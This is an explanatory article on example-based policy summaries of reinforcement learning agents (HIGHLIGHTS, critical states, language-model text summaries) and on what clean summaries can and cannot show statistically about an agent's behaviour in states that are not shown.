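# Example-based policy summaries and what they cannot show about an agent's behavior

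## Policies, states and summaries made of examples

A policy summary is a small set of examples, usually short video clips or still pictures, that shows a person how a trained agent generally behaves. An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and adjusts its behavior according to a numerical reward. Engineers use this method, called reinforcement learning, to train programs that play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. The finished decision rule, or policy, is usually stored in a neural network, and a person can learn little about what the agent will do by reading the network's numbers. With a summary, the person watches the agent act in a few selected situations and infers how it behaves in others.

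*Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) posed how to summarize an agent's strategy as a research problem. Work on this problem now forms a small branch of explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to make reinforcement learning agents understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from the years up to 2024 and counted 29 on policy summaries.

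### The terms, with one game as the example

In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers Pac-Man through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding four ghosts. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses a version in which a regular pellet earns 10 points and a power pellet 50. Eating a power pellet also makes the ghosts edible for a short time, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points. The ghosts chase Pac-Man with 80% probability and otherwise move at random.

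In Pac-Man, the agent is the program that plays the game. A state is one situation in the game, including the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, the remaining pellets and whether the ghosts are edible. In each state the agent has at most four actions (left, right, up, down), and the points it earns are its reward. The policy is the rule that determines the agent's action in each state. Some policies name a single action, while others give every action a probability and draw one at random. A trajectory is a run of consecutive states and the actions taken in them, and a clip is a video of one trajectory. Researchers model this set-up as a Markov decision process, which consists of the set of states S, the set of actions A, a reward function R and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

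A good policy has to look ahead, since a step toward a pellet may earn 10 points now and end the game two moves later. Many agents therefore work with Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, a standard training method, the program corrects this estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

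Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has landed in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction. After enough games, the agent can play by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The agents in the Ms. Pac-Man experiments computed each Q-value as a weighted sum of seven features of the situation and the move, instead of storing a separate value for every state. Two positions with the same feature values therefore had the same Q-values, however different they looked on the screen. Amir and Amir trained three such agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and after training they scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average.

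An agent encounters some states far more often than others. The training distribution describes how often each state occurs when the agent runs in its training environment. For a Ms. Pac-Man agent, it includes many states in quiet corridors, fewer from narrow escapes, and none from mazes outside the training environment.

### Why people want summaries

Even Pac-Man has too many states for a person to check a policy one state at a time. If the maze had only 100 squares, Pac-Man and four ghosts could stand in 100⁵, or ten billion, arrangements, without counting which pellets remain. Looking at one arrangement per second would take more than three hundred years. Checking a self-driving car's policy is harder still. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) points out that the car's states combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances and readings from several kinds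 of sensor, and that even a very experienced driver has probably never considered many of them, such as a tire exploding on a nearby car.

Watching whole episodes, the obvious alternative to a summary, is burdensome and mostly uninformative, according to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. A bored viewer may stop paying attention and miss an important state.

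An average score takes almost no time to read, but it can hide where an agent fails. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic in a highway simulator, one for 10,000 training iterations and the other for 3,000. The first crashed once per 700 time steps on average and the second once per 640, so they look nearly equal by this measure. Yet the second policy failed in a few simple traffic scenarios that the first handled easily. Many crashes in this simulator were unavoidable because the agent could steer but not brake, and those crashes probably hid the difference between the policies.

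Summaries also differ from the more common kind of explanation, which gives the reason for a single decision after the agent has made it. A summary describes the whole policy before anyone uses the agent.

### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

Amir and Amir modeled their summaries on the short highlight videos of players that sports scouts show to clubs. These videos tend to show only successes, but Amir and Amir wanted a summary to include the situations that matter, whether the agent handles them well or badly.

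The formal problem is to choose k trajectories, each l states long, from recordings of the agent. The budget k limits how much time and effort the viewer has to spend. The method shows trajectories because a single state out of context means little to most people, just as it is hard to judge a driver from one second of video.

To pick the trajectories, the algorithm scores every state by its importance, the gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value in that state:

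I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Both the maximum and the minimum are taken over all actions a. Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost close by on the left, and the agent's Q-values are 900 for up, 880 for right, 850 for down and 100 for left. The importance of this state is 800. In an empty corridor with Q-values of 500 and 490, the importance is 10. By the agent's own estimate, the worst action would lose a lot of reward at the junction and very little in the corridor.

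With the settings that Amir and Amir published, the algorithm then works as follows.

1. It runs the trained agent through 50 simulated games, and at every step it computes the importance of the current state and keeps the latest 40 states in memory.
2. As long as the summary holds fewer than five clips, the current state gets a place in it. Once the summary is full, a state gets in only if its importance exceeds the lowest importance in the summary, and the clip with that lowest value drops out.
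3. When a state gets in, the game runs on for 10 more states, and the algorithm saves the 40 latest states as the clip. The viewer will therefore see 29 states of lead-up, the important state itself, and 10 states of aftermath.
4. After each admission the algorithm considers no new state for the next 50 steps, so that clips do not overlap.

After the fiftieth game, five clips remain, containing 200 states in all. The procedure makes only one pass through the games and never stores a whole game, so it needs little computation and memory. Viewers in the experiments saw the five clips as short animations, with the game score hidden so that they would judge the play itself. They picked the better of two agents more often with these clips than with random clips or the first clips of play.

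If the most important states all resemble one another, a summary chosen by importance alone shows the viewer nearly the same situation several times. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that takes diversity into account. It compares the importance of each new state only with that of the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state only if the new one is more important.

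Suppose a full summary contains a ghost escape with importance 800 and, as its least important entry, a dash for a power pellet with importance 300. The agent then makes a very similar escape with importance 700. Plain HIGHLIGHTS adds the second escape and drops the dash, since 700 is more than 300. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares 700 with the first escape's 800, so it leaves out the second escape and keeps the dash. This requires someone to define how similar two states are. Amir and Amir suggest the Euclidean distance between lists of feature values, which works where such lists exist.

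The recipe also works with other importance scores. *I Don't Think So* (2021) defines a summary as the k trajectories that score highest on whatever importance function the designer supplies. It also describes an extension of HIGHLIGHTS that scores states by the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. The junction above has a gap of 20, so it would rank first under one score and near the bottom under the other.

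### Critical states

Huang and colleagues arrived at a similar idea from robotics in the same year. They observe that the robot's next action matters little in most states of most tasks, but matters a great deal in a few. A car alone on a highway can drift a little to either side, but a car has to slow down at once if the vehicle directly in front brakes hard. They call states like the second one critical, meaning that the policy strongly prefers a few actions over the rest.

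They give two ways to compute this. The first looks at the policy's probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(s) = − Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

In this formula, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. The entropy is 2 bits when four moves are equally likely and zero when one move is certain. A state is critical if its entropy falls below a threshold t that the designer sets.

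The second definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if the best action beats the average action by more than a threshold:

max Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions > t

Acting at random in such a state would be much worse than acting well. Because this measure uses an average, it behaves differently from HIGHLIGHTS, as a few invented Q-values show.

| State | Q-values | Best minus worst (HIGHLIGHTS) | Best minus second-best | Best minus average (critical states) |
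|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 500, 490 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Junction, one fatal move | 900, 880, 850, 100 | 800 | 20 | 217.5 |
| Trap, one safe move | 900, 100, 100, 100 | 800 | 800 | 600 |

HIGHLIGHTS gives the junction and the trap the same score, although three of the four moves at the junction are fine. The critical-state measure ranks the trap far higher.

Both definitions need a policy with no strong preference among actions when the choice matters little. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action in every state, and the entropy rule would then count every state as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The resulting agent acts randomly where the choice has little effect and decisively where it has a large one. In practice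 they found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can collect the randomness bonus through quirks of its environment.

A trained policy has far too many critical states to show, and many of them look alike. For the highway simulator, Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical 10%, or 1,000 states. They sorted these into ten groups with a standard clustering method, which treated states as similar if they produced similar activity in the last hidden layer of the policy's own network. The viewer then saw how the policy acted in ten states, the most critical one from each group.

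### What the summaries are for

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne proposed policy summaries to help people make decisions, and both of their papers name three uses: choosing between agents that could do the same job, working alongside an agent (such as a surgeon with a surgical robot), and deciding how much autonomy to grant an agent or whether to approve its strategy. Their 2019 paper adds that the right examples depend on the use. Someone choosing between two search-and-rescue robots needs states in which the robots act differently, while an operator looking for one robot's blind spots probably benefits more from important states.

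Huang and colleagues aim to help people decide whether to deploy a robot and, once it is running, when to take control from it. The viewer compares the policy's critical states with the states she considers critical. The list may include a state that should not be there, such as an empty crosswalk where the car always stops, or omit one that should be, such as a red light. It may also show the right state with the wrong action. Any of these is a reason not to deploy the robot.

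Example-based policy summaries have been proposed as a way to help people choose between agents, predict an agent's actions and work with it on a task. The HIGHLIGHTS experiments tested the choice between agents. Amir and Amir left measuring the other two uses to later work.

### Newer forms

Later work has changed almost every part of the method. *I Don't Think So* builds its summary from states in which two agents disagree, which suits a viewer choosing between them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS clips with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward into components. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends summaries to teams of agents and tests them with 20 people.

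Other designs adapt to the viewer. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, which replaces the fixed summary with clips that match the user's query about the agent's behavior. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, start from what the user currently believes about the agent's reward and select the demonstrations that should do most to correct that belief. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a classroom version in which students see demonstrations of increasing difficulty, take tests along the way, and may get further demonstrations after a wrong answer.

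Written summaries depart the most from summaries made of examples. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) let an agent play 50 episodes in a small grid world with keys, doors and lava. A rule-based program turned every observation and action into plain English, and GPT-4-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a description of the policy from this log. For each agent, they generated ten descriptions and kept one of medium typicality, because the most typical tended to be vague and the least typical focused on details of single situations. In a large user study, also reported in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), 75.5% of participants preferred the text to video highlights.

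Text summaries state generalizations that viewers of clips must infer. One summary says that the agent consistently avoids lava, whereas a clip shows it avoiding lava once. The text is more convenient, but it is still based on 50 episodes in one environment, and the language model can get even those wrong. Another summary said that the agent frequently checks for walls on adjacent tiles, and all the experts who reviewed that claim rejected it.

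### From the shown states to the rest

Every use on the list above requires the viewer to draw conclusions about states other than the shown states, meaning those in the summary. Huang and colleagues consider a working robot that reaches a state its supervisor considers critical. If the policy also treats the state as critical, she should trust the robot, because she has already watched and approved its actions in critical states. Otherwise, she should take over immediately.

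But she has seen only ten states, and the one in front of her is almost certainly not among them. She has to judge from those examples which other states the policy treats as critical, and then assume that it acts as well there. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a considerable burden on her. They also don't settle whether to trust a policy that performs very well in training although its critical states look wrong. They suspect that nobody should, because there are probably states outside the training distribution that it cannot handle.

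Often the clips in a summary look right. The agent dodges the ghosts or brakes for the pedestrian, and a reviewer is asked to approve it for a maze or road it has never encountered. She then has to judge what she can conclude about the states the clips don't show.

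## Finding out how the shown states were chosen

A reviewer needs to know where five good clips came from before she can conclude anything from them. Someone ran the agent in a simulator, recorded the states it visited, and used a selection rule to keep a few of them. A dangerous situation can be missing because it never came up in the simulator or because the rule left it out, and the reviewer can't tell which from the clips. Whoever supplies a summary should therefore also name the environment and give the number of runs and the selection rule with its settings.

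### Which states the simulations visited

HIGHLIGHTS draws its clips from 50 games, and Huang and colleagues drew their critical states from 10,000 time steps of driving. In both cases the trained agent ran in its training environment, so the recordings follow the training distribution. No selection rule can make a maze or road from elsewhere appear in such a summary. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticizes global explanations because they often rely on a limited set of trajectories and typically offer no formal way to evaluate how well they apply to new situations.

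A summary can also miss rare situations inside the training environment. A situation that occurs in one game out of 100 has a 60% chance of not occurring in 50 games (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605) and a 5% chance of not occurring in 300. Running more games therefore helps with rare states, but not with states that the environment never produces.

The agent's habits narrow the recordings further. A driving agent that always keeps to the right lane is never recorded in the left lane, so a reviewer can't see what it would do if roadworks forced it over. *I Don't Think So* compares two agents by letting one play and checking at every step which action the other would have taken. The playing agent determines which parts of the game the pair reaches, so the algorithm then swaps the roles and runs again, which isn't possible when summarizing a single agent.

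### What each rule keeps

The simplest rule shows the first few clips of play, which over-represents openings and leaves out everything that happens late in a game. Amir and Amir found that these clips misled people most in what should have been the easiest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games. They suspect the better agent took more risks early on. One participant expected that agent's "risky turns" to end its game sooner, although it scored far more on average.

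Random clips show each kind of situation roughly as often as it occurs, so they are the best guide to typical behavior, but a small sample will mostly show routine play. If one clip in 50 contains a narrow escape, five random clips will include no escape 90% of the time. The best Ms. Pac-Man agent could lure ghosts toward a power pellet and then eat them. Its HIGHLIGHTS summary showed this skill, but only some of its random summaries did.

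Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that choosing states by importance tends to bring out extreme behavior, in states where a bad action would be much worse than the best one. They consider this useful where the stakes are high. But the clips may be so far apart in time that a viewer can't tell how the behaviors fit together.

Selecting states by importance also hides how often they occur. In a five-clip summary, a ghost escape takes up one clip whether it happens once in 50 games or in every game. Amir and Amir concede that a summary should show viewers how likely each state is, because viewers may otherwise give single events too much or too little weight.

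They also concede that the score can break down when an agent has many possible actions, since it depends on a worst action that the agent would never consider. Huang and colleagues divided the steering in their highway simulator into 200 actions. At almost any moment, one of these might put the car off the road, so the gap between the best and worst actions is large even on an empty straight road. Huang and colleagues' own measure, which compares the best action with the average, is less affected by this problem.

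HIGHLIGHTS can also miss important states because of how it spaces them. After it admits a state, the clip runs for 10 more steps, but the algorithm considers no new state for 50. If Pac-Man gets into worse trouble 15 steps after the admitted state, the summary can't show that moment.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that adds diversity, includes less important situations if they differ from those already in the summary. This can reveal failures. The summary of the weakest Ms. Pac-Man agent, for example, included a clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man, which participants often mentioned when they explained their choice. However, the rule over-represents unusual situations and only detects differences that the similarity measure includes. If the features leave out the weather, a wet road and a dry road count as the same situation, and the summary keeps only the more important one.

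Huang and colleagues guard against repetition differently, by sorting critical states into ten groups and showing one state from each, whether the group holds five states or 400. Their procedure drops the least critical 90% of recorded states before grouping, so none of those can appear in the summary. It also measures similarity by activity in the policy's own network. If the network responds in nearly the same way to a pedestrian and to a road sign, the two probably land in one group, and the reviewer sees only the one with the higher score.

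Other selection rules have their own biases. The method in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states that the policy is likely to move between, then selects states that many of the paths out of each group pass through. In a maze of four rooms, it picks the doorways. A viewer can see from these where the agent is heading, but the method would probably leave out a dangerous corner that few paths cross.

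Other rules pick the examples from which a learner can best reconstruct the whole policy. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compares several versions. According to *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025), this approach weights the reconstruction error by how often states occur in the agent's trajectories, so errors in states the agent never visits do not count.

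### Importance depends on the agent's own estimates

The main bias in choosing states by importance comes from the Q-values. They are the agent's own estimates, so the agent's training affects which states the reviewer sees when judging it. *I Don't Think So* points out that Q-values depend on the training algorithm and the reward function and don't represent a ground truth.

Suppose a self-driving car can either brake or drive on. At a red light, it estimates Q-values of 10 for braking and 2 for driving on, which are about right. Then a pedestrian steps into the road where there is no crosswalk. The true values are now 10 for braking and, say, −90 for driving on, but the car estimates 9.9 and 10.0.

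| State | Agent's Q-values (brake, drive on) | Importance | Actual values (brake, drive on) | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 10, 2 | 8 | 10, 2 | 8 |
| Pedestrian, no crosswalk | 9.9, 10.0 | 0.1 | 10, −90 | 100 |

With correct values, the pedestrian state would rank first in the summary, but the agent's values give it an importance of 0.1, so almost any other state is chosen ahead of it. The reviewer sees the car stop at red lights but never sees it hit the pedestrian. Running more simulations doesn't help, because the state gets the same low score every time it comes up. Even if the recordings contain the collision, HIGHLIGHTS selects states using only the Q-values, not what happened next. The collision would appear in the summary only if it happened to fall within a clip chosen for another state.

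Selecting for diversity doesn't reliably help either. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the pedestrian state's importance with that of the most similar state in the summary, and 0.1 will rarely be the higher score. The critical-state measure gives 4 for the red light and 0.05 for the pedestrian, so selecting by it also leaves out the pedestrian state.

Such an error can easily arise because Q-learning corrects the estimate for an action in a given state after the agent takes that action there. If no pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk during training, the agent's estimate for that situation carries over from states that its network represents similarly, perhaps an empty road.

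Importance does expose some mistakes. If the agent wrongly valued stopping at an empty crosswalk at 10 and driving on at 2, that state would score 8 and the reviewer would see the pointless stop. If it valued driving on at 10 and braking at 2 with the pedestrian in the road, she would see the collision. The score hides a mistake only in states where the agent wrongly estimates that the choice hardly matters, and those states include the dangers it has not learned to recognize.

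Amir and Amir acknowledge that different agents may consider different states important, and that low-quality agents might not recognize the states that people would consider important. Their first experiment may reflect this, since participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best of the three agents. One explanation they offer is that the two less-trained agents had less accurate Q-values, which made their summaries worse. The other is that weak agents have fewer skills to show. If the first explanation is right, the method works worst on the agents that most need checking.

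To depend less on one agent's judgment, they suggest combining importance values from several agents. *I Don't Think So* does something similar with pairs of agents. Where two agents choose different actions, the program lets each continue for a few steps, adds up both agents' value estimates for the state where each path ends, and ranks the disagreement by the difference between the two sums. Looking ahead matters because each agent may rate the other's choice as poor even when the choice makes little difference. For instance, one car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, and a few seconds later they are in the same place.

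In the pedestrian example, a second agent that brakes would disagree with the first, and the state would probably rank high. But two agents trained in the same simulator can easily share a blind spot. If both drive on, they don't disagree, so the summary won't show the state.

### Which episodes a text summary draws on

A summary written by a language model doesn't need an importance score. In SySLLM, the method of Admoni and colleagues, the model reads a log of complete episodes, so any collision in those episodes is in its input, whatever the agent's Q-values were. The reviewer should still ask which episodes were logged. Admoni and colleagues logged 50 episodes for each grid-world agent, all from that agent's own environment, but only five for an agent in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Crafter episodes are long, and when a log exceeds what the model can read at once, their program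 splits it and has the model summarize each part, then summarize the summaries. A rare event therefore appears in the final summary only if the model includes it both times.

The language model also selects what to mention. One of the grid-world agents had to find a key and unlock a door. It succeeded in 93% of 500 test episodes, so a log of 50 episodes would contain three or four failures on average. Yet the insights that Admoni and colleagues list from this agent's summary describe efficient episodes with nearly maximal reward, and none mentions a failure.

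Giving the model more episodes would make rare events more likely to appear in the log and statements about frequency more accurate. It wouldn't widen the distribution, because every episode would still come from the same environment. The method's stated aim is to reflect the actual distribution of behaviors under the policy, and that distribution depends on where the agent runs. Crafter generates its maps randomly, so its episodes vary more than those of a fixed maze, but only within what the generator can produce. Finding out how the agent behaves in other environments requires running it in them.

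The experts who checked the summaries couldn't have noticed this gap, because they watched videos of the agents, about two minutes long, in the same environments. Their agreement is evidence that the text describes those episodes well. Admoni and colleagues leave predictions about new scenarios to future work.

### The argument that critical states are enough

Huang and colleagues respond to the worry about missing states by arguing that a user doesn't need to know what a robot would do everywhere, since the choice of action matters little in most states. Let C_h be the set of states that the user, an expert at the task, considers critical, and C_π the set that is critical under the policy. Any state s that the robot meets then falls under one of three cases.

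1. The user does not consider s critical (s ∉ C_h). By definition she doesn't care which action the robot takes, so she leaves it alone.
2. Both the user and the policy consider s critical (s ∈ C_h and s ∈ C_π). She has seen how the policy acts in its critical states and has approved it, so she trusts it.
3. The user considers s critical and the policy does not (s ∈ C_h and s ∉ C_π). She missed this omission when she approved the policy, and she should take control at once.

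Without the summary she couldn't tell case 2 from case 3, so she would either interfere with a robot that was about to do the right thing or trust one that wasn't. Their example of case 3 is similar to the invented car above. The car's policy treats red lights and people on crosswalks as critical, but not a pedestrian crossing where there is no crosswalk. A passenger who has studied the critical states might still ride in the car, ready to take over when someone steps into the road.

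The argument works if she knows both her own set and the policy's. Her own set can have gaps, and a state that she wrongly thinks harmless falls under case 1, where nobody intervenes. Huang and colleagues admit that their method assumes a user who knows the task, an assumption that may not hold for more complex tasks. She has to infer the policy's set from ten pictures, and above all she has to notice which states are missing.

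If none of the ten pictures shows a pedestrian, the policy may not treat pedestrians as critical, which is the warning needed in case 3. But perhaps no pedestrian appeared in the 10,000 recorded steps, or one appeared in a state that was grouped with a higher-scoring state. The pictures would look the same in all three situations, and only in the first is it clear that she should take over.

Huang and colleagues used the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball, to test whether people notice gaps. They made up sets of critical states with at most one error each and divided 72 participants into six groups. Five groups each saw a different set, and the sixth read only that the policy won 95% of the time. One set showed the policy handling one critical situation correctly but left out another, in which the paddle has to move up immediately. People who saw this set did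 not rate the policy significantly lower than people who saw a complete and correct set. But a wrong action in a critical state significantly lowered the ratings on all three questions, about trust, willingness to deploy, and whether the robot needed help.

Participants may have noticed a little more than their ratings show. When asked whether they would take control in particular states, those who had seen a set with a missing or unnecessary critical state tended to say yes more often, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues think people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. On a real road, where there are many more possible dangers, a gap is presumably harder to notice. The user also has less time to act on it, and Huang and colleagues note that by the time a robot fails in a critical state, it may be too late to recover.

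### Why a bad example counts for more than a good one

Huang and colleagues say they have a hunch that a policy with odd critical states will fail somewhere outside its training distribution. One of their results partly fits this. The weaker of their two highway policies, which failed in some simple traffic scenarios, treated at least two harmless situations as critical. But it failed in the simulator it had trained in, so the result isn't evidence about other environments. Even if the hunch is correct, normal-looking critical states wouldn't be a reason to rule out failure.

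Examples can refute a general claim about an agent's behavior but can't prove it. One clip of a car driving into a pedestrian refutes the claim that the car always brakes for pedestrians. Clips of the car braking can't prove the claim, however many there are, because a flawed agent can produce them too.

How much good clips are worth depends on how likely the rule was to show the flaw. Let p be the reviewer's probability, before she watches anything, that the agent has a certain serious flaw, and d the probability that the summary would show the flaw if it existed. If the summary then shows no sign of it, Bayes' rule gives

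P(flaw | no bad clip) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

Suppose she starts at p = 50%. A clean summary lowers her estimate to 9% if the procedure would catch the flaw nine times out of ten, but only to 47% if it would catch it one time in ten. For the pedestrian error in the invented car, d is close to zero under selection by importance, so a clean summary should barely change her estimate.

A clip that ends badly doesn't always show a bad decision, since many crashes in the highway simulator were unavoidable. A move that looks reckless may be a good one, like the early risks taken by the best Ms. Pac-Man agent. A clip of a real mistake shows that the agent can make it but not how often it does, since the rule may have picked the only such case in 50 games. The reviewer can investigate all of this because she has the clip and can ask for more like it, but she has nothing to follow up when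 the rule leaves a mistake out.

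## Working out what the examples say about states not shown

Once the reviewer knows where the clips came from, she can try to work out how much she can infer from them about the rest of the agent's behavior. Sometimes she can calculate a numerical estimate with a few lines of arithmetic, but in other cases no number of clips would be enough to support one.

### Random episodes, same environment

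An episode is one complete run, such as a game of Ms. Pac-Man or a car trip. Suppose someone draws n episodes at random from the agent's runs and shows a viewer all of them, and none contains a failure. Suppose also that the agent will later work in exactly the same environment. A failure can be anything the viewer cares about, such as a collision, as long as she defines it before she starts watching.

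Let f be the agent's true failure rate. An episode is clean with probability 1 − f, so n independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If f were large, a clean sample would be a surprising piece of luck. By the usual convention, she rules out every f that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest f that survives satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

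Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The shortcut 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is accurate enough for about 30 or more episodes.

| Clean episodes | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five clean games, the length of a typical video summary, can't rule out that the agent fails in almost half its games. Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the job. A delivery robot with that rate will fail about 100 times in 10,000 trips. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take three million clean episodes. The method still works when the sample contains a failure. One failure in 50 episodes raises the bound from 6% to about 9%.

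The probability that the failure rate lies below the bound also depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. She can account for her prior belief with the Bayes formula for clean summaries, where d is the probability that the sample would show the flaw if the agent had it. For random episodes, she can calculate d. If the flaw shows up in 5% of games, d is 92% for a sample of 50 random games, and a clean sample lowers her estimate of the probability that the agent has the flaw from 50% to 7%. If the flaw shows up in one game per thousand, d is only 5%, and a clean sample lowers her estimate only to 49%.

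It also matters whether she watched whole episodes. Fifty random clips without a failure put an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate per clip. If a game lasts 20 clips and failures occur independently across clips, up to 70% of games could still contain a failure.

The bound also assumes that nobody discarded an earlier sample. An agent that fails in 45% of its games gets through five in a row without a failure only 5% of the time. But a supplier who draws 20 samples of five games has a 64% chance of getting at least one sample without a failure to show. The agent must also stay the same throughout. If it keeps learning after the test, the bound applies only to its earlier policy.

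### Clips that a rule selected

A HIGHLIGHTS summary contains five clips from 50 games. A reviewer who sees no failures in the clips might count them as five clean episodes, which would give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, or as fifty, which would give 6%. Neither bound is justified, because the formula only works if the summary is as likely to show a failure as anything else in the recordings.

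An agent might fail in half its games because it doesn't recognize a certain danger. Someone who watches five random games then has a 3% chance of seeing no failure. But HIGHLIGHTS doesn't pick out dangers that the agent doesn't recognize, so it fills its summary with other clips from the 50 games. The chance that the summary shows no failure is therefore close to 100%, although the agent failed in about 25 of the games.

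The calculation can be corrected, at least in principle, by including the probability c that a failure in a recorded game is visible in the summary. If the games are treated as independent, a summary of n games shows no failures with probability (1 − cf)ⁿ. The earlier bound therefore applies to cf, and dividing it by c gives the bound on f.

- If the rule always shows a failure when there is one (c = 1), five clean clips chosen from 50 games are as good as 50 random games, and the bound is 6%.
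- If it shows one failure in ten, the bound is 58%.
- At one in twenty, the result is above 100%, so the clean summary rules out nothing.

A good selection rule can therefore make five clips far more informative than five random ones. But c depends on how well the agent's Q-values reflect real danger, which is part of what the reviewer is trying to find out. It also varies by type of failure, so even if the summary would include all of an agent's ordinary crashes, c may be near zero for a blind spot.

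The simplest remedy is to get the rate from a count instead of from the clips. The program has already simulated all 50 games, so it can count the collisions or lost games and print the total next to the summary. The reviewer then has her bound for n = 50 and can use the clips to see how the agent plays. This works for failures that a program can detect. A pointless stop at an empty crosswalk is harder to count automatically, so for such behavior she needs some whole episodes drawn at random.

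### Use that differs from testing but overlaps with it

Agents rarely work in exactly the environment where they were tested. If everything that can happen in use could also have happened in testing, only with different frequencies, a weaker form of the bound still holds.

Write P(τ) for the probability of an episode τ in testing and Q(τ) for its probability in use. (This Q has nothing to do with Q-values.) Let W be a number such that Q(τ) ≤ W · P(τ) for every episode, which means that no episode is more than W times likelier in use than in testing. The failure rate in use is the sum of Q(τ) over all episodes that end in failure, and so

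failure rate in use = Σ Q(τ) ≤ W · Σ P(τ) = W · (failure rate in testing)

With 300 clean test episodes and W = 10, the bound on the failure rate in use is 10 × 1% = 10%.

For example, fog might cover 2% of a car's test trips and 20% of its trips in use. Foggy trips are then ten times as likely in use and clear ones slightly less likely, so W is 10. The result makes sense because only about six of the 300 test trips were foggy, and six clean trips are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39% in fog. With fog on a fifth of all trips, that alone could cause failures on about 8% of trips. A tester who notices this in advance can run 300 foggy trips instead, and if they are all clean, the bound for fog falls to 1%.

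W is much harder to keep small when the environment's transition probabilities differ between testing and use. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability of the agent's action and the probability of the next state. The agent is the same in testing and in use, so its action probabilities cancel when Q(τ) is divided by P(τ). If only the starting states become more or less frequent, W is the largest ratio of a starting state's probability under Q to its probability under P. If the transition probabilities change too, Q(τ)/P(τ) also includes a ratio for each step, and these ratios multiply.

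The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man chase Pac-Man with 80% probability. If they did so with 90% probability in use, the ratio for a single decision by a single ghost would be at most 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Over 40 decisions in which the ghost always chases, it would reach 1.125⁴⁰, or about 111. The bound after 300 clean games would then be 111%, which rules out no failure rate, even though a player would probably call the two versions the same game. This is a worst case, and the real failure rate might rise only a little, but the bound has to cover an agent whose failures all lie in the games that became more common.

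The reviewer can still get a bound if some situations in use were impossible in testing, provided they are rare. If a share ε of episodes in use contain such a situation, and the agent fails in all of them, its total failure rate is at most W times the test bound, plus ε. In the fog example, if 2% of trips also involve something the simulator can't produce, the bound goes from 10% to 12%. She has to get ε from a source other than the summary, perhaps records of human drivers on the same roads. A small ε limits how often the agent fails, but not how bad the failures are.

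### States that testing never reached

For an off-distribution state, one that testing never produces, W is infinite and the formula gives no information. No other formula can do better, because the test record is compatible with every possible behavior in such states.

1. Let V be the set of all states that occur in the test record, π the agent's policy, and π′ any policy that matches π in V and does whatever it likes everywhere else.
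2. The probability of the record is a product of starting probabilities, transition probabilities and action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, and all of them belong to states in V.
3. π and π′ agree in V, so the record has exactly the same probability under both.
4. By Bayes' rule, the record therefore can't change the reviewer's relative confidence in the two policies:

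P(π | record) / P(π′ | record) = P(π) / P(π′)

A summary adds nothing to the full record, except perhaps a ranking by Q-values, and two agents' Q-values can also agree on the visited states V and differ elsewhere. Even with only ten unvisited states and four actions in each, 4¹⁰ policies, or just over a million, fit the same record.

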